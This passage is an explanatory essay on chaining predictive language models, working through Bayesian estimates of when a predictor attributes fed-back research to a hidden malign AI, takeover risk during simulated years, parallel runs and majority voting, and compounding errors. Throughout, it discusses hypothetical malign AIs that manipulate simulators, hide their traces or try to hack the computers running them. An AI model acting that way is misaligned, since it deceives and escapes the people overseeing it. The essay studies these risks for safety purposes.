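The calculations so far assume that the predictor is given the whole history. Suppose the team runs short of space and includes only the most recent review. In the detection example, the probability that the method works is then 36% after a review that reports success and 4% after one that reports failure, whatever came before. Ten successes in a row would raise the probability to 99.9% with the full history, but it stays at 36% with only the latest review.

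In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends up when each generation learns its language from the one before. In their model, a learner hears some sentences, uses Bayes' rule to infer which language produced them, and then speaks new sentences to the next learner. Every learner starts with the same prior, the probabilities it gives the possible languages before hearing anything. If each learner samples a language in proportion to its probability given the sentences, the chain converges to the prior. After enough generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language is close to that language's prior probability, whatever language the first speaker used.

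The proof uses the same identity as the martingale property. If one learner's language follows the prior, the sentences that learner speaks follow the prior's forecast. The next learner's inferences, averaged over those sentences, then give back the prior. So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. The chain of learners is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. By the standard theory of such chains, it will reach the prior from any starting point as long as it can move between all the languages and doesn't cycle through them in a fixed order. Griffiths and Kalish's intuitive explanation is that the original data is a single piece of information, while the prior influences every learner afresh. They also showed that the process is a form of Gibbs sampling, a common statistical method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution.

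Their simplest example has two languages that agree on half of all objects. Speakers make errors 5% of the time, and learners give the first language a prior probability of 60%. If the first person speaks the second language, the probability that a later person speaks the first language starts at zero and approaches 60%. Each generation shrinks the remaining gap to about 40% of its previous size, so about 1% of the original gap is left after five generations.

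If learners always choose the most probable language instead of sampling, then with the same numbers the first language ends up with about 95% of later learners. The share would be the same if the prior had favoured that language by only 51 to 49. Users often set a language model to choose the most likely continuation. A chain of such predictions, with no memory beyond the last output, could likewise make a slightly preferred output appear almost every time.

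Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the convergence of such chains to find out what GPT-4 assumes before seeing any evidence. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put it in a fresh prompt and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question, and the answers settled after 1 to 11 rounds, depending on the topic.

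The results looked reasonable where Zhu and Griffiths could check them. For everyday quantities such as the running time of a film, GPT-4's most common answers matched those from similar experiments on people. Its answers were more accurate than people's for the reigns of the pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate. Zhu and Griffiths also used the recovered priors to predict GPT-4's separate judgements about causes. The recovered prior had a smaller error than a flat prior for causes that produce an effect (0.19 against 0.21), but a slightly larger error for causes that prevent one (0.27 against 0.26).

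They then turned to future events, which language models often decline to predict when asked directly. To find a date for superhuman AI, they gave GPT-4 a year for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow. The next prompt used a year drawn at random between 2024 and the answer. They set the starting point of every chain using a maximum year of 2200, but the median answer after 12 rounds was 2042. The same method gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. For comparison, they cite a 2023 survey in which experts put the chance of superhuman AI by 2047 at 50%.

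These dates depend on the rule for drawing the next year, which Zhu and Griffiths chose for its simplicity. The method also assumes that GPT-4 samples its answers in proportion to their probability. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) revisits the task of estimating proportions and proposes a way to tell whether a model is sampling or making a fixed choice. Even if the assumption holds, the dates reflect GPT-4's prior assumptions in 2024. Twelve rounds of prediction removed the influence of the starting point but added no knowledge about the future.

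A team that wants to go beyond the model's defaults therefore has to carry information forward. Keeping the fifty real papers and the latest review in every prompt isn't enough, because the chain would still settle into whatever the model predicts from those papers alone, apart from the effect of the changing dates. A single request could have produced that. The chain returns to the defaults more slowly when each output passes on more information. In the two-language example, if the languages never agree and speakers never make errors, every learner recovers the previous language exactly and the chain never leaves its starting point. A review that also records what each group tried and why it failed gives the next round much more to build on than one that only reports whether the detector worked, though it also passes on any mistakes.

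## How improbability accumulates when predicted research is fed back in

Importing each output under today's date is one way to carry information forward, but changing a review's date also changes what it is evidence of. In the running example, the 2027 review reports that a lie detector worked on small language models and failed on large ones. With its original date, the review sums up a year's work by several groups. If it is dated December 2026 instead and placed next to fifty real papers that contain none of these results, it may be evidence that somebody ran a year of experiments in secret, invented the results, or has an AI that can do a year's research overnight.

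This is why Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding outputs back naively. The problem also grows with each round, because by the third the predictor has to account for two years of research that arrived on the same day.

### What each import does to the odds

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* turns the objection into a calculation. Let *x* be the probability that the condition in the prompt comes true naturally, in a world with no malign AI behind the scenes. Assume again that a malign AI would make the condition come true with a probability of about 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a malign AI by the ratio of the two probabilities:

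odds of a malign AI after the prompt = odds before × (1 ÷ *x*)

Suppose the predictor starts with a 0.1% probability that a malign AI is already at work, which is odds of 1 to 999. Suppose also that a year of research would appear overnight by natural means one time in 100. The first import raises the odds to 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. A second import that is just as surprising raises them to 10,000 to 999, or about 91%. After a third, the probability is 99.9%.

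This can happen even if the reviews are dull and entirely correct. Each import makes the natural explanation 100 times less probable, while the malign explanation accounts for any amount of sudden research equally well.

This limits how improbable a team's conditions can safely be. If the starting odds of a malign AI are 1 to 999, any condition with a natural probability below 1 in 999 makes a malign AI the more likely source of the answer. Two imports with a probability of 1 in 100 each have a joint probability of 1 in 10,000, well below that limit. The table shows how many imports it takes to fall below it.

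| Natural probability of each import | Imports needed if the starting chance of a malign AI is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 100 | If it is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Even odds are a very late point to stop. A team that accepts at most a 1% risk, starting from odds of 1 to 999, can't use any condition less likely than about one in ten, so it couldn't make even one import like those in the example.

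*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* sets a different limit, based on what the team would otherwise do. After the prompt, the odds that the answer is natural are *x* divided by the starting odds of a malign AI. If these are worse than the odds that some other plan would succeed, the simulation isn't worth running. The lowest usable *x* is therefore the odds of a malign AI multiplied by the odds that the other plan works. If that plan works half the time, the limit is again 1 in 999. If it works only one time in ten, the limit falls to about 1 in 9,000, so a team with poor prospects could justify a much more dangerous request. The post warns that approaching this limit would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts. The same rule determines when to stop. As safe results accumulate, using them becomes a better plan, and the case for another simulation weakens.

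All of these numbers are illustrative. The post leaves open how to safely test a model's prior for malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues think the starting probability could be quite high by the time anyone builds a strong enough predictor, if only because its data wouldn't show what other AI laboratories had in secret. They suggest training on older data, which replaces the probability that a malign AI exists now with the probability that one existed back then. However, the predictor would then have less information and couldn't be used for questions about the future.

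### Where the compounding stops

The improbability doesn't accumulate indefinitely. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the predictor would eventually reach the correct explanation, that a predictive model like itself produced the research, and feeding in more research would then no longer be surprising. They still consider this conclusion dangerous, because the predictor might not predict that the most likely model of this kind is aligned. It would then continue by predicting text written by an AI with unknown intentions.

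They also mention a more benign possibility, that the predictor could infer that the prompt comes from a world in which the whole field is further along. This one difference might explain several imports at once. Suppose the first import is still a one-in-100 event, but the second has a one-in-five chance given the first. The odds of a malign AI are then multiplied by 500 instead of 10,000, and its probability after two imports is 33% rather than 91%. Multiplying by the same factor each time is therefore close to a worst case, because it treats the imports as independent, and two consecutive reviews of the same field are not.

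### Improbability that does no harm

A forward-dated chain also becomes less probable as it grows, eventually falling far below any plausible floor. As with a summer's exact weather, this low probability is harmless in itself, because a malign AI wouldn't explain an ordinary history any better. As long as the team uses every review it samples, the probability of a malign AI stays the same on average, by the martingale property.

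This protection is lost once the team starts selecting. Suppose that each year it keeps only a review reporting progress that human researchers would make one year in eight, and that a malign AI would fake every time. Each review then multiplies the odds of a malign AI by 8. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, the probability of a malign AI is 0.8% after one year, 34% after three and 80% after four. The chain still crosses the floor in its fourth year, even though the dates are all in order, because a run of good years is also improbable.

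The exact wording of a review adds little to the problem. Any particular page is extremely improbable, but if a malign AI would imitate a human reviewer, the page is about equally improbable whether a human or the AI wrote it, so the wording does little to favor either explanation. Only the kind of event that the page reports still matters. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* therefore advises using the broadest condition that still gets the desired result, however specific the planning behind it was.

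For a chain, that would mean importing as little as possible. The team could import only one finding from the 2028 review, that the detector failed because of the examples used to build it. Somebody might well notice that today. If each imported finding had a one in five chance of being noticed today, four such imports would raise the probability of a malign AI from 0.1% to 38%, whereas two full reviews raise it to 91%. But as with any short output, the next round would have less to build on.

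### The risk from simulated time

A malign AI might also arise during the simulated period, however ordinary the prompt is. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* treats this as a separate part of the simulation risk. Asking for ten years of history might be fine, but if a user asks for 1,000 years under very weak conditions, people in the simulated world will probably build a misaligned AI at some point, and the user will receive its output.

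If the predictor gives a malign AI a 5% chance of arising in any year, the chance that one has arisen by the end of ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

After twenty years the risk is 64%. Dividing the period into smaller steps doesn't change the risk, because a chain of 120 one-month steps still covers ten years. A chain does give the team the early years separately, and the first year's review is safe 95% of the time. The team could also discard any chain in which a takeover becomes visible. If this caught half of the malign AIs, the risk at ten years would fall from 40% to 25%, and the remaining risk would come from AIs that were good at hiding.

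Importing does not remove this risk, even though every request covers only one year. Each request still carries a 5% risk, so over ten rounds the chance that at least one review came from a malign AI is again 40%, and a single bad output stays in every later prompt. Importing helps only if the danger increases with time. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% now and rises by one percentage point a year. A forward-dated chain then has a 43% chance of meeting a malign AI within ten years, while an import chain that repeats the current year ten times has a chance of just under 10%. The team has to weigh that reduction in risk against the improbability of ten years of research arriving at once.

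The two risks also make each other worse. Hubinger and colleagues note that the further ahead the simulation goes, the less improbable a condition has to be before a malign AI becomes the best explanation. At 5% a year, the probability of a malign AI reaches about 40% after ten years. A condition that would otherwise come true half the time, which is harmless today, then raises that probability to 57%.

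A user can also start from an improbable condition that makes later years safer. Hubinger and colleagues consider an all-out nuclear war that sets civilization back a long way but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue working. Suppose the predictor gives such a war a natural probability of one in 50, and the yearly risk of a malign AI afterwards is 0.5%. Conditioning on the war raises the initial probability of a malign AI from 0.1% to almost 5%, and the ten years add about another 5%. The total is about 9%, compared with 40% without the war.

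The calculation has to use the predictor's probabilities, which may differ from the user's. If the predictor has learned enough about international politics to give the war a one in 10,000 chance, the same prompt makes a malign AI 91% likely from the start. Hubinger and colleagues think users can avoid this mistake for future events by first asking the predictor how likely they are. They expect this to be much harder when the prompt describes a present that differs from the real one, as an imported review does.

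### Parallel runs

Hubinger and colleagues prefer to run many short simulations side by side, each on a different part of the problem, without feeding the results back in. The probability of each condition can then stay well above the floor. If the starting odds of a malign AI are 1 to 999 and each run has a one-in-100 condition, three independent parallel runs have a 25% chance of including at least one answer from a malign AI. After three such imports in a row, the predictor would assign a 99.9% probability to a malign AI.

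The risk still grows with the number of runs. If each run has a probability *p* of returning a malign AI's output, the user can expect one after about 1/*p* runs. If *p* is 1%, that is 100 runs, and the chance of at least one malign output among them is 63%. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that a single malign output is enough for disaster, so the growing risk puts a hard limit on how much research a team can collect.

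The limit is much weaker if the runs succeed or fail together. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to a malign AI existing, and the user doesn't know which. Then either all of the answers come from a malign AI or none do. If the user thinks there is a 1% chance that the probability is 1, the risk is 1% whether there is one run or 100. More runs add risk when the predictor's probability is between 0 and 1, because each run is then a fresh draw.

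A real predictor would probably be somewhere in between. According to *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, it would probably be less uncertain about the world than its users are, which favours correlation. But a malign AI that knew this could leave no trace on the internet, which would keep the predictor uncertain about whether the AI exists. The average probability would stay the same, but the runs would become less correlated, making a large batch more dangerous.

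Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking the same question in several similar runs and taking the majority answer. This would outvote an occasional malign output, so many more questions could be asked before the majority was wrong. The method fails if a malign output does harm before the vote, and they give the example of a predicted AI whose text is an attempt to hack the computers it is running on. Majority voting is also hard to apply to research, since two good reviews of the same field could differ on almost every page.

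Even the best parallel work doesn't provide serial thinking. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the ban on feeding outputs back rules out most schemes that break a problem into pieces and pass the answers along. They leave open conditioning on people having found a good way to divide up alignment research, so that the predictor does some of the dividing.

### Simulating the work or doing it

The earlier comparison of a single request with two separate ones left out the option of doing some of the work for real. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* treats this as a choice between simulating a plan and executing it. Suppose that a plan would succeed in the real world with probability *c*, and let *n* again be the chance that the simulated world has no hidden malign AI. By the earlier formula, simulating the plan's success gives a safe answer with probability *nc* ÷ (*nc* + 1 − *n*).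 This is greater than *c* whenever

*n* > 1 ÷ (2 − *c*)

If a plan has almost no chance of success, simulation is better once *n* exceeds one half, but if the plan works nine times in ten, *n* has to exceed 91%. This comparison assumes the real world has no malign AI, since otherwise both options fail, and it counts every natural simulation as a success.

A plan with two independent steps can be simulated or executed in five ways. The table compares them for *n* = 0.9, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the natural chances of success at the first and second steps.

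| Approach | Probability of success | *x*₁ = 0.9, *x*₂ = 0.1 | *x*₁ = 0.1, *x*₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate both steps together | *nx*₁*x*₂ ÷ (*nx*₁*x*₂ + 1 − *n*) | 45% | 8% |
| Simulate each step separately | [*nx*₁ ÷ (*nx*₁ + 1 − *n*)] × [*nx*₂ ÷ (*nx*₂ + 1 − *n*)] | 42% | 22% |
| Execute step one, simulate step two | *x*₁ × *nx*₂ ÷ (*nx*₂ + 1 − *n*) | 43% | 5% |
| Simulate step one, execute step two | *x*₂ × *nx*₁ ÷ (*nx*₁ + 1 − *n*) | 9% | 5% |
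| Execute both | *x*₁*x*₂ | 9% | 1% |

Simulating both steps together is always better than simulating one and executing the other. When the formulas are multiplied out, they have the same numerator, but the joint simulation has the smaller denominator. Executing a step risks an ordinary failure, while a simulation can be conditioned on that failure not happening, though this adds some risk from a malign AI. The post calls the result strange, because it would seem sensible to do the easy half oneself and request only the hard half.

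Across other values, it is best to execute very good plans, simulate middling ones in one piece, and simulate poor ones in separate pieces. This appears to favour small steps for research far beyond the current state of the art, where every step is unlikely.

The formula for separate requests doesn't apply to an import chain, however, because the second prompt contains the first result and the predictor has to account for both. Even if importing made the first result no less likely, the second answer would be as risky as a joint request, and the team would already have taken the risk of the first request. With two one-in-ten steps, the chance that both answers are safe is 47% of 8%, or about 4%, compared with 8% for a joint request. Under these assumptions, an import chain does worse than asking for everything at once unless the greater accuracy of short predictions makes up the difference.

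The formulas also assume that each step's chance of success is fixed in advance. That suits a plan that might go wrong, but not one that might take too long. In the post's example of a plan that might take too long, solving alignment takes 35 years on average and dangerous AI arrives after an average of 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, the solution comes first only about 8% of the time. If simulations saved ten years, this would rise to 50%. A total simulation risk of 20% would then be well worth taking, because the chance of success would still be 40%.

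### Would a malign AI meet any condition?

If a malign AI would meet the prompt's condition only with probability *q*, the prompt multiplies the odds of a malign AI by *q*/*x* instead of 1/*x*. Hubinger and colleagues note that this lowers the floor in proportion to *q*.

There are good reasons to put *q* well below 1. The AI would have to care about influencing people who simulate its world, guess what they will condition on, and be able to arrange it without being noticed. An AI that had taken over for some other purpose might never publish a review of lie detection. The imported text is also the predictor's forecast of what human researchers would write, and a malign AI might write something different.

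With a *q* of one in 50 and an *x* of one in 100, the first import only doubles the odds of a malign AI, from 1:999 to 2:999. But a low *q* may reduce the multiplier only once. The malign AIs still possible after one import are those that publish research for simulators to find, and they would presumably do it again. The second import then multiplies the odds by the full 100, raising the probability of a malign AI to 17%, and a third raises it to 95%. So in this example, a low *q* lets the team make about one more import. It would make a lasting difference only if the AI had to guess again each time and failed most of the time.

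In a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn proposed making the AI guess which strategy the user will choose. The user would draw up ten strategies that work equally well and condition on one at random. Even an AI that knew the list could only prepare for one of the ten, so *q* would be at most 0.1. Jermyn suggested that 1,000 different weather patterns might each push a simulated country's politics in a useful direction, and choosing among those would reduce *q* much further.

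Lucassen replied with an example in which four helpful events each have a natural chance of one in four, and the user picks one at random. A malign AI would match the choice a quarter of the time, which equals the event's natural chance, so seeing the event doesn't change the odds that a malign AI is involved. But the events must be mutually exclusive, or the AI could bring about all four and match any choice. Four mutually exclusive events with a chance of one in four each cover every possibility, so one of them was going to happen anyway and the user has gained nothing by conditioning.

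Now suppose that each event has a natural chance of one in eight. The AI still matches the choice a quarter of the time, which is double the natural chance. The user could have got the same result by conditioning on one of the four events happening, which has a natural chance of one half. So randomizing is equivalent to using a broader condition. Jermyn accepted this, though Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on the idea altogether.

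The same reasoning applies to a chain. Sampling already randomizes which review the team imports, so no AI in the predicted world could know which one it would be. But any imported review would describe a year of research that arrived overnight, and the AI would only have to produce research of that kind.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a year of research was unlikely to appear overnight, nothing like that had happened. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on a public code-sharing website. They cover 372 groups of results, including a proof that there are no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis forbids them. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an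 average of three hours of computing.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that solutions to three more long-standing problems were announced within three weeks, on October 26. It also describes complaints from mathematicians that laboratories had flooded the field with papers hardly anyone could read.

Research that appears suddenly can now be explained by a company running its model on a list of problems and publishing the output. A predictor trained on text from late 2026 should therefore give an import a much higher natural probability. Suppose that, without a hidden malign AI, a year of research still has a 1% chance of appearing overnight from human work alone, plus a 24% chance from an openly announced AI. With starting odds of 1 to 999, the probability of a hidden malign AI is then 0.4% after one import and 1.6% after two, compared with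 9% and 91% if human work were the only natural source. It takes five imports to reach even odds.

That weakens the objection considerably, but it also changes the predictor's estimate of who is writing. In this example, the predictor would attribute the first import to an ordinary AI about 96% of the time and to human researchers, whose work the programme set out to obtain, only 4% of the time. If the predictor assigned even a 1 in 50 chance that an openly announced research AI was writing manipulatively, that would add about 2 percentage points of risk, more than the hidden AI contributes.

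Hubinger and colleagues propose a partial remedy for cases where a predictor may be predicting an AI. The prompt would state that developers build AIs by a method known to be relatively safe. They regard this as a backstop because it requires knowing which methods are safe.

News of powerful research AI could also raise the starting probability of a hidden malign AI. If it rose from one in 1,000 to one in 20, the probability at the new rate would be 17% after one import, compared with 9% in the original example, and 46% after two, compared with 91%. Whether October 2026 made importing safer therefore depends on whether the news changed the starting probability or the rate more, and nobody has measured either in a real model.

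The little evidence on how models explain sudden research advances suggests a different failure, in which they mistake real results for fiction or hallucination. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems by an earlier version of its Astra model. In thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a commentator who posts as 1a3orn describes giving the bare list to Anthropic's Fable model and asking what process had produced it. Fable's top suggestion was a fictional scenario about superhuman AI mathematics. After the October release, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the results. She recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that the model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination".

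These are two anecdotes about assistants answering questions, and the models may not have seen news of the results in training. Still, both models explained real research as something else, and neither explanation involved a malign AI. A predictor that takes its prompt for fiction will continue with more fiction, so an import chain could fail quite harmlessly by returning invented reviews in the style of a story about the future. Models trained on the autumn's news should be less likely to make this mistake, at least about mathematics.

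Mathematics may be a special case because a model can finish a proof in hours without a laboratory. Lee reports that OpenAI had put about 300 of its main results into a form that a computer can check. A review of lie detection, by contrast, depends on experiments. Many of these run on computers, so a year of them might plausibly appear in a week, but studies that need human volunteers take longer. The natural probability of an import will therefore vary by field and be lowest where research depends on slow events in the world.

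Research with an ordinary origin can still be wrong. Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, along with a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more.

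## How errors compound from step to step

In a chain of predicted reviews, each output depends on the ones before it, so a single mistake can spread, as OpenAI's sign error did. This can happen with any predictor that is sometimes wrong, even if the AI isn't malign.

An error here is something that an accurate predictor would almost never have written, such as a 2028 review that misreports what the 2027 review found, or a forecast based on a badly wrong probability. A prediction can fail to come true without being an error. If the predictor rightly assigns a 50% chance to a fix for the lie detector in 2028 and the chain samples a fix, the chain may depart from real history even though the prediction was accurate.

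### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error, independently of the others, and nothing ever corrects one. Errors then build up like the departures from Bayesian behaviour that Falck and colleagues describe: 82% of chains are still free of errors after ten steps, and just under 50% after 35. In general,

steps until half of all chains contain an error = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − error rate per step)

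If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of completing a task without a mistake falls to about half after 69 steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, this takes 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to make an optimistic point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy looks trivial on a single-step test, but it doubles the length of task a model can complete.

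The calculated reliability of a chain of reviews depends heavily on what counts as a step. If a review makes 20 claims and each is right 98% of the time, all 20 are right only 67% of the time, and a chain of ten such reviews is free of errors less than 2% of the time. But the formula counts the whole chain as failed after any single error, even a minor one. If the 2027 review gets a dataset's name wrong, the 2030 review will probably be no worse.

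Errors do more damage when they all point in the same direction. Suppose a field grows by 5% a year and the predictor assumes 6%. After one year its forecast is 1% too high, which is hard to notice. After 20 years it is 21% too high (1.06²⁰ ÷ 1.05²⁰), and after 73 years it is double the true value. If the predictor were instead wrong by one percentage point in a random direction each year, most of the errors would cancel, and the forecast after 20 years would typically be off by about 4%. A steady bias, such as slight over-optimism about research every year, adds up roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while random errors grow only with the square root of that number.

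### Outside the training data

So far the error rate has stayed the same throughout the chain. It may well rise as the chain grows, because the predictor learned from real documents and more and more of its input is its own output.

Robotics researchers met this problem when they trained machines to imitate an expert. A program that learns to steer by copying a good driver gets examples only from the middle of the road. If a small mistake takes the car towards the verge, the program is in a situation the driver never demonstrated, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further off. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on the learner's losses grows with the square of the task's length.

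The square comes from the worst case, in which the learner gets everything wrong after its first mistake. If ε is the chance of a mistake at each step in familiar situations, the chance that the learner has gone wrong by step *t* is at most *t*ε. Summing over *T* steps gives at most ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2 expected mistakes, so doubling the length roughly quadruples this limit. The table compares this worst case with independent errors when ε is 2%.

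| Steps | Expected mistakes if errors are independent | Expected mistakes if the first error ruins every later step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| 80 | 1.6 | 40.7 |

A learner that can recover from its mistakes does much better. If it takes three steps to get back on track, each mistake affects about three steps, and the total error again grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Ross and Bagnell proposed training the learner over several rounds of interaction, so that its training includes the situations its own mistakes lead to.

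Language models may have some ability to recover from errors without special training, because scientific writing includes many failed replications and retractions. If the 2028 review wrongly reports a fix, the model might predict a 2029 review in which other groups can't reproduce it. But the predicted failure to replicate is as much a guess as the fix was, and the model could just as easily "refute" a correct result.

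### Stepping or jumping

A chain of predictions can also fail without its errors snowballing. In an exercise from Dive into Deep Learning's *Working with Sequences*, a simple model learns to predict the next value of a noisy wave from the previous four almost as well as the noise allows, with an average squared error of about 0.05. The exercise then feeds the model its own predictions. At 64 steps ahead, the error is about 0.25, half the error from always guessing the wave's average. Over longer runs, the forecast flattens towards a constant while the real wave keeps rising and falling.

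The model had learned to output the average of the last four values. Averaging works very well over a single step, because the wave hardly moves and the noise is large, so the model had little to gain from learning the wave's shape. It failed over longer distances because it had never learned that shape, not because its errors fed on each other. A predictor of yearly reviews could similarly do well by assuming that next year's review will resemble this year's, and it would then miss every turning point. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that one could iterate a model that robustly predicts a minute ahead, but whether this works depends on what the model learned in order to predict that minute.

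Economists have compared iterated and direct forecasts on real data for decades. To forecast unemployment two years from now, one can fit an equation that predicts one month ahead and apply it 24 times (an iterated forecast), or fit a separate equation that predicts two years ahead (a direct forecast). Much of the theoretical literature favoured the direct forecast, on the grounds that simple one-month equations are never quite right and iterating them compounds their errors.

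In *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) tested this on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They forecast each series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, using only the data available at the time. The table shows the average squared error of the direct forecast divided by that of the iterated forecast, so a number above 1 means the iterated forecast was more accurate.

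| Series | Months of history in the equation | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135 series) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, and their advantage grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, though the gains were mostly modest. When Marcellino and colleagues compared eight methods for each series, an iterated one was the most accurate for 70% of the series at three months and 81% at two years.

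They explain this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Iterating makes better use of limited data. The period they studied contains more than 500 months but only 22 separate two-year stretches, so the estimates for a two-year equation are noisier. The direct forecast is safer if the one-month equation is wrong, because it doesn't repeat the same error 24 times. Prices and wages, for example, depend on a long past, so an equation with only four months of history was badly wrong for them and the direct forecast was better. With 12 months of history, that advantage disappeared. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reach much the same explanation from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*.

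This is mildly encouraging for language models. Their training data has plenty of short steps and very few examples of a ten-year jump, so stepping should work better than jumping directly. The results for prices also suggest keeping a long history in the prompt. But these equations predict a single number and feed back their best estimate of it, whereas a chain of reviews feeds back one sampled document with all its accidental details. Language models can also start to imitate flaws in their own earlier output, which these equations can't do.

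### When a model's own mistakes are in the prompt

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of those in the main test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, far higher than its first-turn accuracy suggests.

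Accuracy may fall partly because the prompt gets longer, whatever it contains. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the model's previous answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When the history contained no errors, the largest models Sinha and colleagues tested, which have more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Greater size had solved the problem of long prompts but not this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation fits the view of a language model as a predictor. If the history contains many arithmetic mistakes, the most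 likely continuation contains more of them. By the same logic, if a prompt in a chain includes a careless review, the model would predict that the next reviewer is careless too.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering, however, were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for getting the task right instead of continuing the text. They may also have worked out each turn afresh, since the researchers found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

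This second explanation would be a problem for chains, because a review of 2029 that ignores the review of 2028 doesn't build on it. The running total is also an easy case, because each turn brings a new word and the dictionary with the right numbers stays in the prompt. When the 2028 review reports an experiment that nobody ran, the model has no correct answer to look up, however long it reasons.

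Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to check their earlier totals before continuing helped one family at first, but the checks filled the prompt and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among many answers helped only slightly. Removing all but the most recent turns did help a lot, because a running total contains everything the model needs. In research, the last output doesn't contain everything needed, so a chain that keeps only that output loses the evidence it started from. A team choosing how much history to keep must therefore weigh the harm from old mistakes against the loss of information.

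Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs of AI agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that something like it appeared in about 20% of failures on a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. These are rough estimates from reading annotated records, and the team notes that people can disagree about which steps count as mistakes in such tasks.

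Newer models make fewer errors per step. In the same study, GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, which implies an error rate of about 0.01% per number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Sinha and colleagues cite its earlier estimate that this length doubles every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It also reported that public models had gone from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If failures were spread evenly over the length of a task, the chance of failing in any given hour would have dropped from 50% to about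 2.5%.

But an agent writing software can run its program and see that it crashes. Much of the improvement may come from getting better at noticing and repairing mistakes, and a chain of predicted reviews has no comparable sign that something has gone wrong.

### Text passed from model to model

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) adapted the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line and compare the result with the original. They had language models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it was about a small car that received compensation for hitting a rock, and it also mentioned an explosion.

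How fast the facts disappeared depended on the language. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost them about four and a half times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. In the hardest version, two models took turns and each round passed through four other languages. A separate model found that only about 5% of the statements in the result agreed with the original after ten rounds, and 4% after 100, so nearly all of the damage happened in the first ten rounds.

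Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the likeliest next token, also mattered. With the temperature close to zero, translations through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed the same. At a temperature of 1, they kept getting worse for all 100 rounds. Stricter instructions also helped. But a chain of forecasts can't just use a temperature of zero, because it needs random sampling to produce different futures. The tests also used only small models, with seven to nine billion parameters.

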